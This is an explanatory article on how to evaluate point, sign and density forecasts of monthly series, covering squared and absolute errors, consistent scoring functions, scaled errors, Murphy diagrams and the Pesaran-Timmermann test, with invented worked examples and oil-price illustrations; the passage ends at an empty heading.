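# Scoring point, sign and density forecasts of a single monthly series

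## One monthly series, three kinds of forecast, and how a test is run

A monthly series has one number for each month, such as the average price of crude oil, an inflation rate or the change in employment. Central banks, traders and government agencies forecast such series in three forms. A point forecast is a single number for the future value. A sign forecast gives only the direction, up or down from the current value. A density forecast is a probability distribution, which gives a probability for every range in which the value might fall. Each form has its own scores, and a forecaster can do well on one and poorly on another.

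Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, averaged $91 a barrel in August 2026, $114 in September and $124 in October. In the November 2026 edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecast an average of around $100 for November and December. This is a point forecast, and it implies a sign forecast that the price will fall from its October level. A density forecast would give probabilities across the range of possible prices. The EIA publishes probabilities for West Texas Intermediate, the main US crude, in a supplement that it first added in October 2009 and that often goes unnoticed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

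### From a density to a number, and why the way back is harder

Suppose a price stands at 100, and a forecaster gives these probabilities for its value in three months.

| Price in three months | 90 | 96 | 104 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 35% | 25% | 20% |

In practice, a density is usually a smooth curve, and the area under it between two prices is the probability that the price will fall between them. Slides from a Bank of Canada (2010) workshop show such curves for oil. Four values are enough to do the arithmetic by hand.

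The mean of this distribution is 0.20 × 90 + 0.35 × 96 + 0.25 × 104 + 0.20 × 125 = 102.6. The median, the value that splits the probability in half, is 96. The same density therefore yields one point forecast above today's price and another below it. A forecaster who reports the mean seems to expect a rise, but the better sign forecast is down, because the probability of a rise is only 25% + 20% = 45%. The one-in-five chance of a jump to 125 pulls the mean above today's price.

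Researchers who start from a density therefore have to choose which number to take from it. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026), whose series include natural gas prices, uses the median. Bastianin, Mirto and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Price of Carbon with Macroeconomic and Financial variables*, use the mean of 5,000 simulated outcomes and predict a rise when it is above the current price. Neither choice is wrong in itself, since the mean suits squared errors and the median suits absolute errors.

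A point forecast alone does not determine the distribution or the chance of a rise. If someone reports only 102.6, the table above is just one distribution that fits. Equal chances of 101.6 and 103.6 also average 102.6, and they make a rise from 100 certain. Equal chances of 92.6 and 112.6 have the same mean but make a rise and a fall equally likely. There may not even be a distribution to recover. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) explicitly allows for point forecasts that people issue without an underlying distribution.

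Turning a point forecast into a density requires adding a width and a shape. For the width, EIA (2009) considered past price volatility, past forecast errors, and the uncertainty in the parameters of a forecasting equation. The agency objected that all three rely on past data and so miss a change in market conditions. It chose implied volatility, the size of future price swings inferred from option prices. For the shape, it assumed a log-normal random walk, as the EIA's James Preciado explained to the Council on Foreign Relations. In a random walk, past changes don't help predict the next one, and "log-normal" means that the logarithm of the future price follows a bell curve.

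In the days up to April 1, 2010, the June futures contract for US crude averaged $83.07, with an implied volatility of 28% a year (EIA, 2010). The agency's 95% interval ran from $68 to $101. The formula 83.07 × exp(±1.96 × 0.28 × √T), with T the time left in years, reproduces both ends if T is about 0.127, or six and a half weeks, which is about how long the June options still had to run. The interval combines the point forecast of $83.07 with the volatility implied by the options market and an assumption about how prices move.

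### Origins, horizons and windows

The forecast origin, t, is the month in which someone makes a forecast, and the horizon, h, is the number of months from the origin to the target month. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write a forecast as ŷ(t+h) = g(X(t), θ), where g is the forecasting model and θ is its parameters. X(t) is all the information available at the origin, so the model may not use anything dated later than t.

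The October edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) is unusually clear about its X(t). The agency finalised its inputs on October 1, so the forecast excludes any extra oil from the G7 countries' October 2 announcement. The origin matters a great deal in this market. The agency's forecast of the average Brent price in the fourth quarter of 2026 was $91 in September and $105 in October. Its November figures imply about $108, the average of October's actual $124 and $100 for each of the other two months. All three forecasts have the same target, but it would be odd to credit the November one with more skill, since a third of the quarter was already over.

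A single forecast proves very little, so researchers generate more from past data. They fit the model on data up to some past month, called the origin, then forecast and record the error. They then move the origin forward and repeat. Keeping the origin fixed gives only one forecast per horizon for a single series, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that its errors may reflect the conditions of that particular period.

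As the origin moves forward, the estimation window (the months on which the researcher fits the model) changes too. If the first window covers months 1 to 60, an expanding window grows to months 1 to 61, then 1 to 62. A rolling window keeps its length by dropping the oldest month each time, so it covers months 2 to 61, then 3 to 62. An expanding window keeps all the data, and according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, most practitioners favour it, especially for short series. A rolling window discards older data, but this stops the model from fitting patterns that disappeared from the series years ago. Researchers can also start with an expanding window and switch to a rolling one once they have enough months.

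The evaluation sample is the set of months used to score the forecasts, and no forecast may be fitted on the month used to score it. Bastianin and colleagues use 136 months of carbon prices and an expanding window, and fit their first models on data from June 2012 to December 2017. Their first twelve-month forecast is for December 2018, so they start the evaluation sample there for every horizon and end it in September 2023. The one-month and twelve-month scores therefore cover the same 58 outcomes. If the one-month scores had started in January 2018, the extra months alone could have caused a difference between horizons.

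Information from the future can slip into such a replay unnoticed. For example, if a researcher smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it, later months affect the earlier values. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) points out that even a clean replay is unavoidably limited because history ran only once, and a model may suit that particular order of events.

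### Ten months of scores

The usual benchmark is the no-change forecast, which predicts the latest known value for every future month. If the series is a random walk whose shocks average zero, no-change is the best forecast, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that any model that beats it has done so by luck. They also warn against judging forecasts by eye. On a chart, a one-month no-change forecast is the series shifted one month to the right, so it appears to follow the outcomes closely even though it misses every turn.

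Here are ten months of invented data for two forecasters, A and B, who each forecast one month ahead. An error is the outcome minus the forecast, so the error of the no-change forecast is the month's change.

| Month | Last known price (no-change forecast) | Outcome | No-change error | A's forecast | A's error | B's forecast | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 2 | 101 | 1 | 105 | −3 |
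| 2 | 102 | 101 | −1 | 103 | −2 | 98 | 3 |
| 3 | 101 | 104 | 3 | 103 | 1 | 107 | −3 |
| 4 | 104 | 106 | 2 | 103 | 3 | 109 | −3 |
| 5 | 106 | 105 | −1 | 107 | −2 | 102 | 3 |
| 6 | 105 | 109 | 4 | 108 | 1 | 113 | −4 |
| 7 | 109 | 107 | −2 | 110 | −3 | 104 | 3 |
| 8 | 107 | 108 | 1 | 106 | 2 | 105 | 3 |
| 9 | 108 | 112 | 4 | 111 | 1 | 115 | −3 |
| 10 | 112 | 110 | −2 | 113 | −3 | 113 | −3 |

The root mean squared forecast error, or RMSFE, is the square root of the average squared error:

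RMSFE = √[(1/n) × Σ(outcome − forecast)²]

Squaring keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling out, and it makes one error of 4 count as much as sixteen errors of 1. A's squared errors add up to 43 and average 4.3, so A's RMSFE is √4.3 = 2.07. B's squared errors add up to 97, which gives an RMSFE of 3.11. The no-change forecast's squared errors add up to 60, which gives 2.45.

The relative RMSFE divides a forecaster's RMSFE by the benchmark's, so a value below one means the forecaster's errors are smaller. A gets 2.07 / 2.45 = 0.85 and B gets 1.27. Some studies, such as *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, leave out the square root and report the ratio of mean squared errors, which for A is 43/60 = 0.72. That makes the same forecasts look 28% better than the benchmark instead of 15%, so readers may want to check which ratio a paper reports.

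The success ratio is the share of sign forecasts that are correct. A was right in months 1, 3, 6 and 9, so its success ratio is 0.4. B was right in every month except 8 and 10, so its ratio is 0.8. The no-change forecast predicts no direction, so researchers commonly compare the success ratio with 0.5, the expected score of a coin toss. That benchmark can be too low. The price rose in six of these ten months, so predicting "up" every time would have scored 0.6 without any forecasting skill.

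A wins on RMSFE and B wins on the success ratio. B usually predicted the direction of the price change correctly but overstated its size, so its higher success ratio is not an artifact of how the ratio is defined. Halving each of B's predicted changes leaves the success ratio at 0.8 and lowers the relative RMSFE from 1.27 to 0.47, far better than A's. That adjustment uses hindsight, since a forecaster in month 1 would have had to learn from earlier errors that halving was a good idea. A's errors stayed small because A was right about the big moves and wrong by modest amounts about most of the others.

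The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a teaching case, gives a more extreme example. A series rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster always predicts a fall of 0.5 and misses by 1, while another always predicts a rise of 100.5 and misses by 100. Their mean squared errors are 1 and 10,000, but an investor who only has to decide whether to buy or sell would prefer the second because the direction is always right. The case also cites Leitch and Tanner (1991), who found that the profits from economic forecasts were more strongly related to directional accuracy than to conventional error measures. A firm drawing up a budget also needs the size to be about right, because a forecast with the right sign but a hundred times the right size could ruin it.

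Neither A nor B issued a density forecast. Scoring one requires other measures, chiefly the log score and the CRPS, which compare the whole distribution with the outcome.

### What makes a comparison fair

A and B could be compared on equal terms because the invented table gave them the same target. This is harder to arrange with real data, where one forecaster may predict a monthly average and another the price on the last day of the month, or one may predict an inflation-adjusted price and the other the market price.

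They also forecast from the same origins and for the same months. In the table, the squared errors of A and of the no-change forecast both add up to 19 over months 1 to 5, so the relative RMSFE for those months is exactly one, and A's whole advantage comes from months 6 to 10. Comparing A's errors in the first five months with the benchmark's errors in the last five would give a ratio of 0.68, but only because the later months were more volatile. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* avoids this problem when it reports results separately for origins with very high gas prices, because it compares each group with the no-change forecast over the same dates.

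Equal information is the condition researchers break most easily, because statistical offices revise their figures. A fair test on past data gives each forecaster the data as they stood at the forecast origin, which economists call the data vintage. Timing within the month also matters. The EIA completed its November forecast on November 5, the day after Brent fell below $100, whereas a no-change forecast from October's average would have been $124. Beating that benchmark would take little skill, and a no-change forecast from the latest daily price would be much harder to beat.

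The last condition is that forecasters know in advance how they will be scored. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that whoever asks for a point forecast should either disclose the error measure in advance or ask for a specific feature of the distribution, such as its mean. Otherwise the evaluation, in Gneiting's words, is "not a meaningful endeavor". If someone had told B that only direction counted, B would have had no reason to take care over size, and it would be unfair to judge B by an RMSFE of 3.11. Comparisons of models can be unfair in the same way. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that rank methods by absolute error after training only their own method to minimise it and all the others to minimise squared error.

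Forecasts can rank differently on different scores, even in the same test. *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020) ranks models that forecast several economic series jointly, once by their absolute errors and once by their log scores, and finds that good density forecasts do not guarantee good point forecasts, especially for inflation. In the carbon study, one large model with twenty predictors had errors 69% larger than those of a no-change forecast at twelve months, but still called the direction correctly 72% of the time. Both figures are for the same target, months and data.

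## Three forecasters of a simulated series: matching the error measure to the point forecast

Two measures of point forecast error can also rank the same forecasters differently, even when one forecaster plainly knows more than the rest. Gneiting shows this with a simulated series, where the researcher knows the true process and can say beforehand which forecaster should do best.

The series is a daily asset value, Y(t) = Z(t)². Z(t) is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²(t), and the variance changes from day to day:

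σ²(t) = 0.20 × Z(t−1)² + 0.75 × σ²(t−1) + 0.05

A large move yesterday raises today's variance, and the effect then fades. In the long run the variance averages 0.05 / (1 − 0.20 − 0.75) = 1. The asset value also averages 1, because the mean of Z² is σ². Squaring makes the values very skewed, with many close to zero and a few very large. The series is daily, but the argument also applies to monthly data.

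Three forecasters predict one day ahead. The statistician knows the formula and the current variance, and forecasts the true mean, σ²(t). The optimist forecasts 5 every day and the pessimist 0.05. These are their average scores over 100,000 forecasts, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
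| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

Absolute percentage error divides the size of the miss by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast. Both are ratios here, so 1 means 100%. The statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist, who ignores the data, wins on absolute error and absolute percentage error, and the optimist wins on relative error.

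### Why the pessimist wins

The outcome has a 68% chance of falling below the statistician's forecast, because Z² is less than σ² whenever Z is within one standard deviation of zero. The median outcome is only 0.455σ². On a day when σ² is 1, the expected absolute error is 0.86 for a forecast of 0.455, 0.97 for the statistician's forecast of 1, and 0.96 for the pessimist's forecast of 0.05. The statistician is above the median and the pessimist is below it, and their expected errors happen to be similar. The pessimist's lead is therefore very small, but a forecaster with no information shouldn't be close to leading.

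The percentage result comes from the outcomes close to zero. If the outcome is 0.0001, a forecast of 1 misses by 9,999 times the outcome, and a forecast of 0.05 misses by 499 times. A positive forecast below the outcome always misses by less than 100%. In theory the expected percentage error is infinite for any forecast above zero, so the huge averages in the table depend on how close to zero the smallest few outcomes were.

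Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who has the statistician's knowledge and also learns the error measure in advance. He forecasts σ² for squared error, 0.455σ² for absolute error and 2.366σ² for relative error, and scores 5.07, 0.86 and 0.75 respectively. For percentage error, he forecasts one ten-billionth every day and scores 1.00. This is the right forecast for that measure, though it is useless to an investor.

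Businesses often use absolute percentage error. In four surveys that Gneiting collected, the share of respondents using it was 9% in 1982, 52% in 1995, 45% in 2006 and 44% in 2007. Academics mostly prefer squared error.

### What each measure rewards

A scoring function S(x, y) gives the penalty for forecasting x when the outcome is y. It is consistent for a feature of the distribution, such as the mean, if a forecaster who reports that feature always gets the lowest expected penalty. Formally, if t is the feature of a distribution F, then for every F and every alternative forecast x,

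E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)], where Y follows F.

The function is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. A feature is "elicitable" if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. The mean and the median are both elicitable, but some popular features are not. One is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, which banks use to measure risk. (Proper scoring rules apply the same idea to whole densities.)

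Squared error is consistent for the mean because the expected penalty splits into two parts:

E[(Y − x)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − x)²

The forecaster controls only the second part, which is zero when x is the mean. The long-run mean is 1, so the optimist's score should exceed the pessimist's by (5 − 1)² − (0.05 − 1)² = 15.10, which is close to the simulated gap of 15.12.

If we raise the forecast x by a tiny amount d, the absolute error grows by d when the outcome is below x and shrinks by d when it is above. If F(x) is the probability of an outcome below x, the expected error changes by d × [F(x) − (1 − F(x))] = d × [2F(x) − 1]. This is negative as long as F(x) is less than one half, so raising the forecast lowers the expected error until the forecast reaches the median.

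Percentage error weights each outcome's absolute error by 1/y, so low outcomes count for more. By the same balancing argument, the best forecast is the median of a different distribution, formed by dividing each outcome's probability by the outcome and rescaling the results to add up to one. For a skewed gamma distribution, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives a best forecast of 2 under squared error, 1.678 under absolute error and 0.693 under percentage error.

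This matters more the closer the series gets to zero. In the first section's example density, prices ran from 90 to 125. Dividing each probability by its price barely changes the probabilities' relative sizes, and the best forecast under percentage error is 96, the same as the ordinary median. Percentage error is therefore fairly safe for an oil price near $100, but not for an inflation rate that can be 0.1% one month and negative the next.

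### Two honest forecasters trade places

Suppose forecasters C and D both correctly believe that the price follows the example density. C reports the mean, 102.6, and D reports the median, 96. Suppose also that the outcomes over twenty such months match the probabilities exactly, so the price is 90 four times, 96 seven times, 104 five times and 125 four times.

| | C (forecasts 102.6) | D (forecasts 96) |
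|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 12.16 | 13.83 |
| Mean absolute error | 9.66 | 9.00 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 9.1% | 7.9% |

C does better on squared error and D does better on the other two measures, although both have the same information. Squaring gives heavy weight to D's misses of 29 in the four months at 125. In the seven months at 96, D makes no error and C misses by 6.6. A difference in one row of the table therefore doesn't show that one forecaster understands the market better.

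### Prices modelled in logarithms

Forecasters often model the logarithm of a price, and then have to turn a forecast of the log back into a price. The obvious method is to take the exponential. If the log of the future price follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², half the probability is below μ. Exponentials preserve order, so half the probability for the price is below exp(μ), which makes exp(μ) the median. The mean is higher:

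E[price] = exp(μ + σ²/2)

A forecaster who reports exp(μ) is in the same position as D, and squared error penalises the gap between exp(μ) and the mean. The table below shows the mean when exp(μ) is 100 and monthly shocks are independent. The volatility of 28% a year is the figure for US crude from the first section.

| Horizon | Mean at 28% volatility | Mean at 50% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100.3 | 101.0 |
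| 3 months | 101.0 | 103.2 |
| 12 months | 104.0 | 113.3 |

At twelve months, the correction improves the score very little. At 28% volatility, the expected root mean squared error is 29.7 with the correction and 30.0 without it. At 50% volatility, it is 60.4 with the correction and 61.8 without it. The improvement is small because the uncertainty about the price is much larger than the gap between the mean and the median.

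These figures also assume that the forecaster knows σ². Bårdsen and Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Levels of log Variables in Vector Autoregressions*, tested the case where the forecaster has to estimate it. They simulated 10,000 samples of 100 observations from a three-variable system, and chose and estimated the model separately for each sample. The uncorrected forecast generally had the smaller root mean squared error for the variables that wander without returning to a fixed level, and its advantage grew with the horizon and the size of the shocks. The correction helped a little for a random walk at short horizons and brought no gain for a variable that returns to its mean.

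Small estimation errors compound. Suppose the log price is a random walk, so each month's value is 1.00 times the last plus a shock, but the forecaster estimates the multiplier as 1.05. The estimated twelve-month variance is then 21.7 times the monthly variance instead of 12 times. At 28% annual volatility, the correction from median to mean alone would raise a forecast of 100 to 107.3 instead of 104.0.

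Bårdsen and Lütkepohl found a similar pattern in quarterly US data on investment and national output from 1947 to 1988. Ariño and Franses (2000) had earlier reported sizeable gains from the correction on the same data, but they averaged the errors over 29 horizons from a single forecast origin. The gains disappeared when many origins were used, and Bårdsen and Lütkepohl recommend leaving the correction out. Two US series are not much evidence, but the simulation gave a similar result, and squared error is the measure on which the correction should do best. There is no reason to use the correction under absolute error, since exp(μ) is already the median.

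*The role of the log transformation in forecasting economic variables* finds that taking logs substantially improves forecasts when it stabilizes the variance of a series, and can make them worse when it doesn't.

### Percentage and scaled errors on one series

Percentage errors became popular because they let people compare series of different sizes. An average error of 15 is excellent for a series that averages 2,000 and poor for one that averages 30. But percentage errors treat high and low forecasts unequally. As the textbook chapter *Error measures* points out, forecasting 10 when the outcome is 8 gives an error of 25%, while forecasting 8 when the outcome is 10 gives 20%.

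The "symmetric" version, sMAPE, divides by the average of the forecast and the outcome instead, which creates a new imbalance. If the outcome is 10, a forecast of 9 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 11 has an error of 9.5%. If the outcome is zero, every positive forecast has an error of 200%, whether 1 or 1,000. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026), a study of monthly series, rejects sMAPE partly because it is not consistent for any standard feature of the distribution.

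That study uses the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed as a standard measure. For a series without a seasonal pattern, it is

MASE = mean absolute error of the forecasts / mean absolute error of one-month no-change forecasts in the estimation window

The denominator of MASE is computed from the data used to fit the model, so MASE can still be calculated when an outcome is zero. On a single series with one fixed estimation window, the denominator is the same for every forecaster. Dividing by it therefore doesn't change the forecasters' ranking or the ratios between their scores, and the best forecast under MASE is still the median.

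Scaling can change whether a forecast appears to beat the no-change forecast, as the ten months of invented data in the first section show. The mean absolute errors were 1.9 for forecaster A, 3.1 for B and 2.2 for no-change. If no-change errors averaged 2.0 in the estimation window, the MASEs are 0.95, 1.55 and 1.10. If they averaged 3.2 because the earlier period was more volatile, the MASEs are 0.59, 0.97 and 0.69. B's MASE is then below one, which suggests that B beats no-change, although B was far worse over the same ten months. Dividing by the no-change error in the evaluation sample shows whether a forecast beats no-change. If the researcher recalculates the denominator at every forecast origin, errors made after calm periods get more weight, and the ranking of the forecasts can change.

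Across many series, the choice between percentage and scaled errors can matter more. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, a forecasting model from Google, with classical methods on simulated data. For one type of series, the seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, ranks first by percentage error. On the same forecasts, an automatically chosen ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors, ranks first by MASE whenever there are at least 48 observations. The paper attributes this difference to percentage error's unequal treatment of high and low forecasts. That is probably part of the reason, but the scores are also averages over many series, which the two measures weight differently.

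### Naming the target, or naming the loss

Real surveys are often vague about both the scoring function and the feature to report, although Gneiting wants one of them named in advance. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, notes that the US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks what inflation rate people "expect", which a statistician would read as a request for the mean. The older Livingston survey asks only for "your forecast".

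Patton argues that even a clear request for the mean is not enough, because squared error is only one of infinitely many scores that are consistent for the mean. Under mild conditions, each of them comes from a convex function φ (one that curves upwards) and its slope φ′:

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

Setting φ(x) = x² gives y² − x² − 2x(y − x) = (y − x)², which is squared error. Other choices of φ penalise forecasts that are too high more than ones that are too low, or the reverse, but the mean is still the best forecast to report.

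Patton proves that all these scores rank two forecasters the same way in the long run if three conditions hold. One forecaster must know everything the other knows and more, both must use correct models, and neither model may contain estimation error. If any condition fails, the ranking can depend on the score. In one of Patton's examples, a "local" forecaster sees a coin toss that moves the series up or down by 1, and a "crisis" forecaster sees whether a rare event, which has a probability of 5%, lowers it by 5. Both make the best possible use of what they see. The crisis forecaster ranks higher under scores that give more weight to low values, and the local forecaster does under scores that give more weight to high ones.

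Estimation error has a similar effect. Patton simulated a series that depends on its last five values and fitted two models to rolling windows of 36 observations (three years of monthly data). The correct model, with five lags, did better under squared error and scores close to it, but a simpler, wrong model with two lags did better under more lopsided scores. Hardly any real forecaster meets all three conditions, so Patton concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should name the exact loss function.

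The evidence from real forecasts is weaker. Patton compared one-year US inflation forecasts from 1982 to 2016. Under squared error, Federal Reserve staff beat the professional forecasters, who narrowly beat the households in the Michigan survey. Both rankings reversed under some other scores that are consistent for the mean. But none of the differences was statistically significant, so the reversals may be noise. Of two individual forecasters in the professional survey, though, one did better under every score Patton tried.

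### Murphy diagrams

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* accepts Patton's point when forecasters are competing for a reward, but notes that naming a single loss is often impossible. A national weather service, for example, has thousands of users with different costs, some of which are confidential. The paper instead proposes comparing two forecasts under all consistent scores at once.

This is possible because every consistent score for the mean is a weighted sum of simple scores. Suppose an investor can pay a price θ each month for a contract that will be worth the outcome y, and buys whenever the forecast x is above θ. If x and y are on the same side of θ, the investor makes the right decision and the penalty is zero. If they are on opposite sides, the penalty is |y − θ|, which is either the loss on a bad purchase or the profit missed by not buying. A Murphy diagram, named after the meteorologist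 Allan Murphy, plots the average penalty against θ. Squared error weights all values of θ equally, and the area under the curve is half the mean squared error.

Here are the total penalties for forecasters A and B over the same ten invented months.

| Purchase price θ | A's total penalty | B's total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 101.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 104.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 107.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 111.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

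At a price of 101.5, an investor who follows A misses a profit of 0.5 in month 1 and loses 0.5 in month 2, while one who follows B makes no mistakes. A is better at the other three prices and has less than half of B's mean squared error, but B would rank first under a consistent score with enough weight on prices between 101 and 102. If A's curve had been at or below B's everywhere, A would have scored at least as well as B under every consistent score, so there would have been no need to choose one.

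That does sometimes happen with real forecasts. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* compares professional forecasters' probabilities of a US recession in the current quarter with those from a model based on interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had the lower curve at every threshold, but the gap was statistically clear only at low thresholds. For inflation, the curves of the professionals and the Michigan households cross, with the professionals doing better at low thresholds and the households at high ones. This may be because the households were more accurate during the high inflation before 1992. The confidence bands include zero at every threshold, so neither survey is significantly better at any of them.

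*Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) adds a formal test to the visual comparison of two curves. The null hypothesis is that a benchmark is at least as good as its competitor at every threshold, and rejecting it means that the competitor is better under at least some consistent scores. If each forecast is better at some thresholds, the choice depends on which thresholds matter to the user, who has to specify them.

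## Monthly stock returns: what a hit rate rewards

A sign forecast predicts only whether the price will end above or below its current level. With stock returns, a forecaster can get a good success ratio, or hit rate, while knowing very little.

Suppose the monthly return on a share index (the percentage change in its price) follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 4.5%, and that each month is independent of the last. The return is positive whenever the random part is above −0.5%, which is 0.5/4.5 = 0.111 standard deviations below zero. The chance of a rise is therefore

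P(rise) = Φ(mean / standard deviation) = Φ(0.111) = 54.4%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A forecaster who says "up" every month will be right 54.4% of the time in the long run.

The same knowledge hardly helps a point forecast. The no-change forecast, a return of zero, has an expected squared error of 4.5² + 0.5² = 20.5. Predicting the true mean lowers this to 20.25, a cut of 1.2%. Estimating the mean from n past months adds 20.25/n to the expected squared error, so the estimate beats no-change only if n is above 81, nearly seven years of data. With five years of data, the estimated mean gives slightly larger errors than no-change, but it still has the correct sign about 80% of the time, and its long-run success ratio is 52.7%. A forecaster who knows only the past average can therefore do worse than no-change on RMSFE and still beat a coin toss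 on direction.

The effect grows with the horizon. Over h months, the mean return is h times as large, but the standard deviation is only √h times as large, because independent shocks partly cancel. The ratio inside Φ therefore grows with √h.

| Horizon | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a rise | Cut in squared error from knowing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% | 4.5% | 54.4% | 1.2% |
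| 3 months | 1.5% | 7.8% | 57.6% | 3.6% |
| 6 months | 3.0% | 11.0% | 60.7% | 6.9% |
| 12 months | 6.0% | 15.6% | 65.0% | 12.9% |

At twelve months, a forecast of "always up" is right 65% of the time because the series rises in 65% of twelve-month periods. This base rate increases with the horizon, so comparing the forecast with a 50% benchmark makes it look skilful, and more skilful at longer horizons.

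Guérin and colleagues use the 50% benchmark for exchange rates and report success ratios as high as 72.6% for the Canadian dollar against the US dollar at long horizons. If a currency drifted one way during the evaluation sample, a forecaster who always predicted that direction would get a high ratio. Monthly averaging can also make forecasts appear to have directional skill when they don't. The study also reports a Pesaran-Timmermann test, which adjusts for the base rate.

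### Calm months and turbulent months

The chance of a rise depends on the standard deviation as well as the mean. If the mean stays at 0.5% but the standard deviation is 3% in calm months and 8% in turbulent ones, the chance of a rise is Φ(0.5/3) = 57% in a calm month and Φ(0.5/8) = 52% in a turbulent one. The expected return is the same in both, so the point forecast stays at 0.5% even though the chance of a rise changes.

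Christoffersen and Diebold (2006) argue in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics* that predictable volatility makes the sign of returns predictable, as long as the expected return isn't zero. Volatility is quite predictable because turbulent months tend to follow turbulent months. If the expected return is zero and the distribution is symmetric, the chance of a rise is 50% however volatile the market is.

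The argument also assumes that the mean is constant, or at least doesn't change in proportion to volatility. If investors demanded a higher return in turbulent months, and the mean rose to 1.33% when the standard deviation rose to 8%, the ratio of mean to standard deviation would be the same as in calm months and the chance of a rise would stay at 57%.

Christoffersen and Diebold find that this kind of predictability is most likely to appear at intermediate horizons, and not in daily or annual returns. The example shows why. Over one day the mean is tiny compared with the standard deviation, so the chance of a rise is close to 50% whatever the volatility. Over several years, calm and turbulent spells average out, and today's volatility says little about the total. In the table below, the monthly variance starts at 3² or 8² and closes a fifth of the gap to its long-run level of 4.5² each month.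 (The calculation treats the total return as normal and a day as 1/21 of a month.)

| Horizon | Chance of a rise, starting calm | Chance of a rise, starting turbulent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 51.5% | 50.5% | 0.9 |
| 1 month | 56.6% | 52.5% | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 63.1% | 57.1% | 6.1 |
| 12 months | 66.8% | 61.2% | 5.6 |
| 5 years | 81.1% | 78.6% | 2.5 |

How fast volatility returns to normal determines where the gap peaks. If volatility moved halfway back to normal each month, the gap would peak at about two months.

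Every probability in the table is above 50%, so the best sign forecast is always "up". A forecaster who tracks volatility perfectly makes the same calls as one who ignores it, and both get the same success ratio. For this reason, Christoffersen and Diebold warn that the usual tests of directional skill are unlikely to detect this sort of predictability.

### The Pesaran-Timmermann test

The best known of those tests checks whether the forecast signs and the realised signs are independent. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed it in 1992, then restated and extended it in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables* (2006). Here is an invented forecaster's record over ten years.

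| | Price rose | Price fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "up" | 57 | 33 | 90 |
| Forecast "down" | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 48 | 120 |

The forecaster was right in 57 + 15 = 72 of 120 months, a success ratio P of 0.60. This is 2.19 standard errors above the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, which most researchers would call significant. But the price also rose in 72 of the months, so forecasting "up" every month would have scored 0.60 too.

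The test begins with the success ratio that the forecaster would get if the calls had no connection with the outcomes. Let y be the share of months in which the price rose, 0.60, and x the share of "up" calls, 0.75. Independent calls would match the outcome with probability

P* = yx + (1 − y)(1 − x) = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55

The forecaster therefore has a lead of 0.05, not 0.10. The next step is to work out how much of a lead luck could produce over T months. Two variances go into this, one for P and one for P*, since the sample also has to supply the estimates of y and x:

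V(P) = P*(1 − P*) / T = 0.002063

V(P*) = [(2y − 1)²x(1 − x) + (2x − 1)²y(1 − y)] / T + 4yx(1 − y)(1 − x) / T² = 0.000575

The statistic is the lead divided by the square root of the difference between the variances:

PT = (P − P*) / √[V(P) − V(P*)] = 0.05 / 0.0386 = 1.30

If the signs are independent, PT follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A value of 1.30 is below 1.64, the 5% threshold for a one-sided test for positive skill, so this record is weak evidence that the forecaster can tell good months from bad.

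Pesaran and Timmermann also show that the statistic is almost equal to √T times the correlation between the two columns of signs, coded as 1 for up and 0 for down. The correlation here is 0.118, and √120 × 0.118 is 1.29. The same correlation would have to persist for about 195 months, or 16 years, for PT to reach 1.64.

In the Economics Network's teaching case, one set of 100 forecasts has a mean squared error of 11 and a PT of 0.75, while another has a mean squared error of 44,558 and a PT of 10.05. A PT of 10.05 is the highest possible with 100 observations, so the second set must have had every sign right.

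The test is undefined when every call is the same. For "always up", x is 1, and P and P* both equal the share of months in which the price rose, so the lead is zero. V(P) and V(P*) are also equal, so the formula divides zero by zero. This is a problem for stock returns, where "always up" is often the best available sign forecast. A researcher can't use the test to judge whether such a forecaster has skill, because calls that never vary contain no information about timing.

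### Signs that run in streaks

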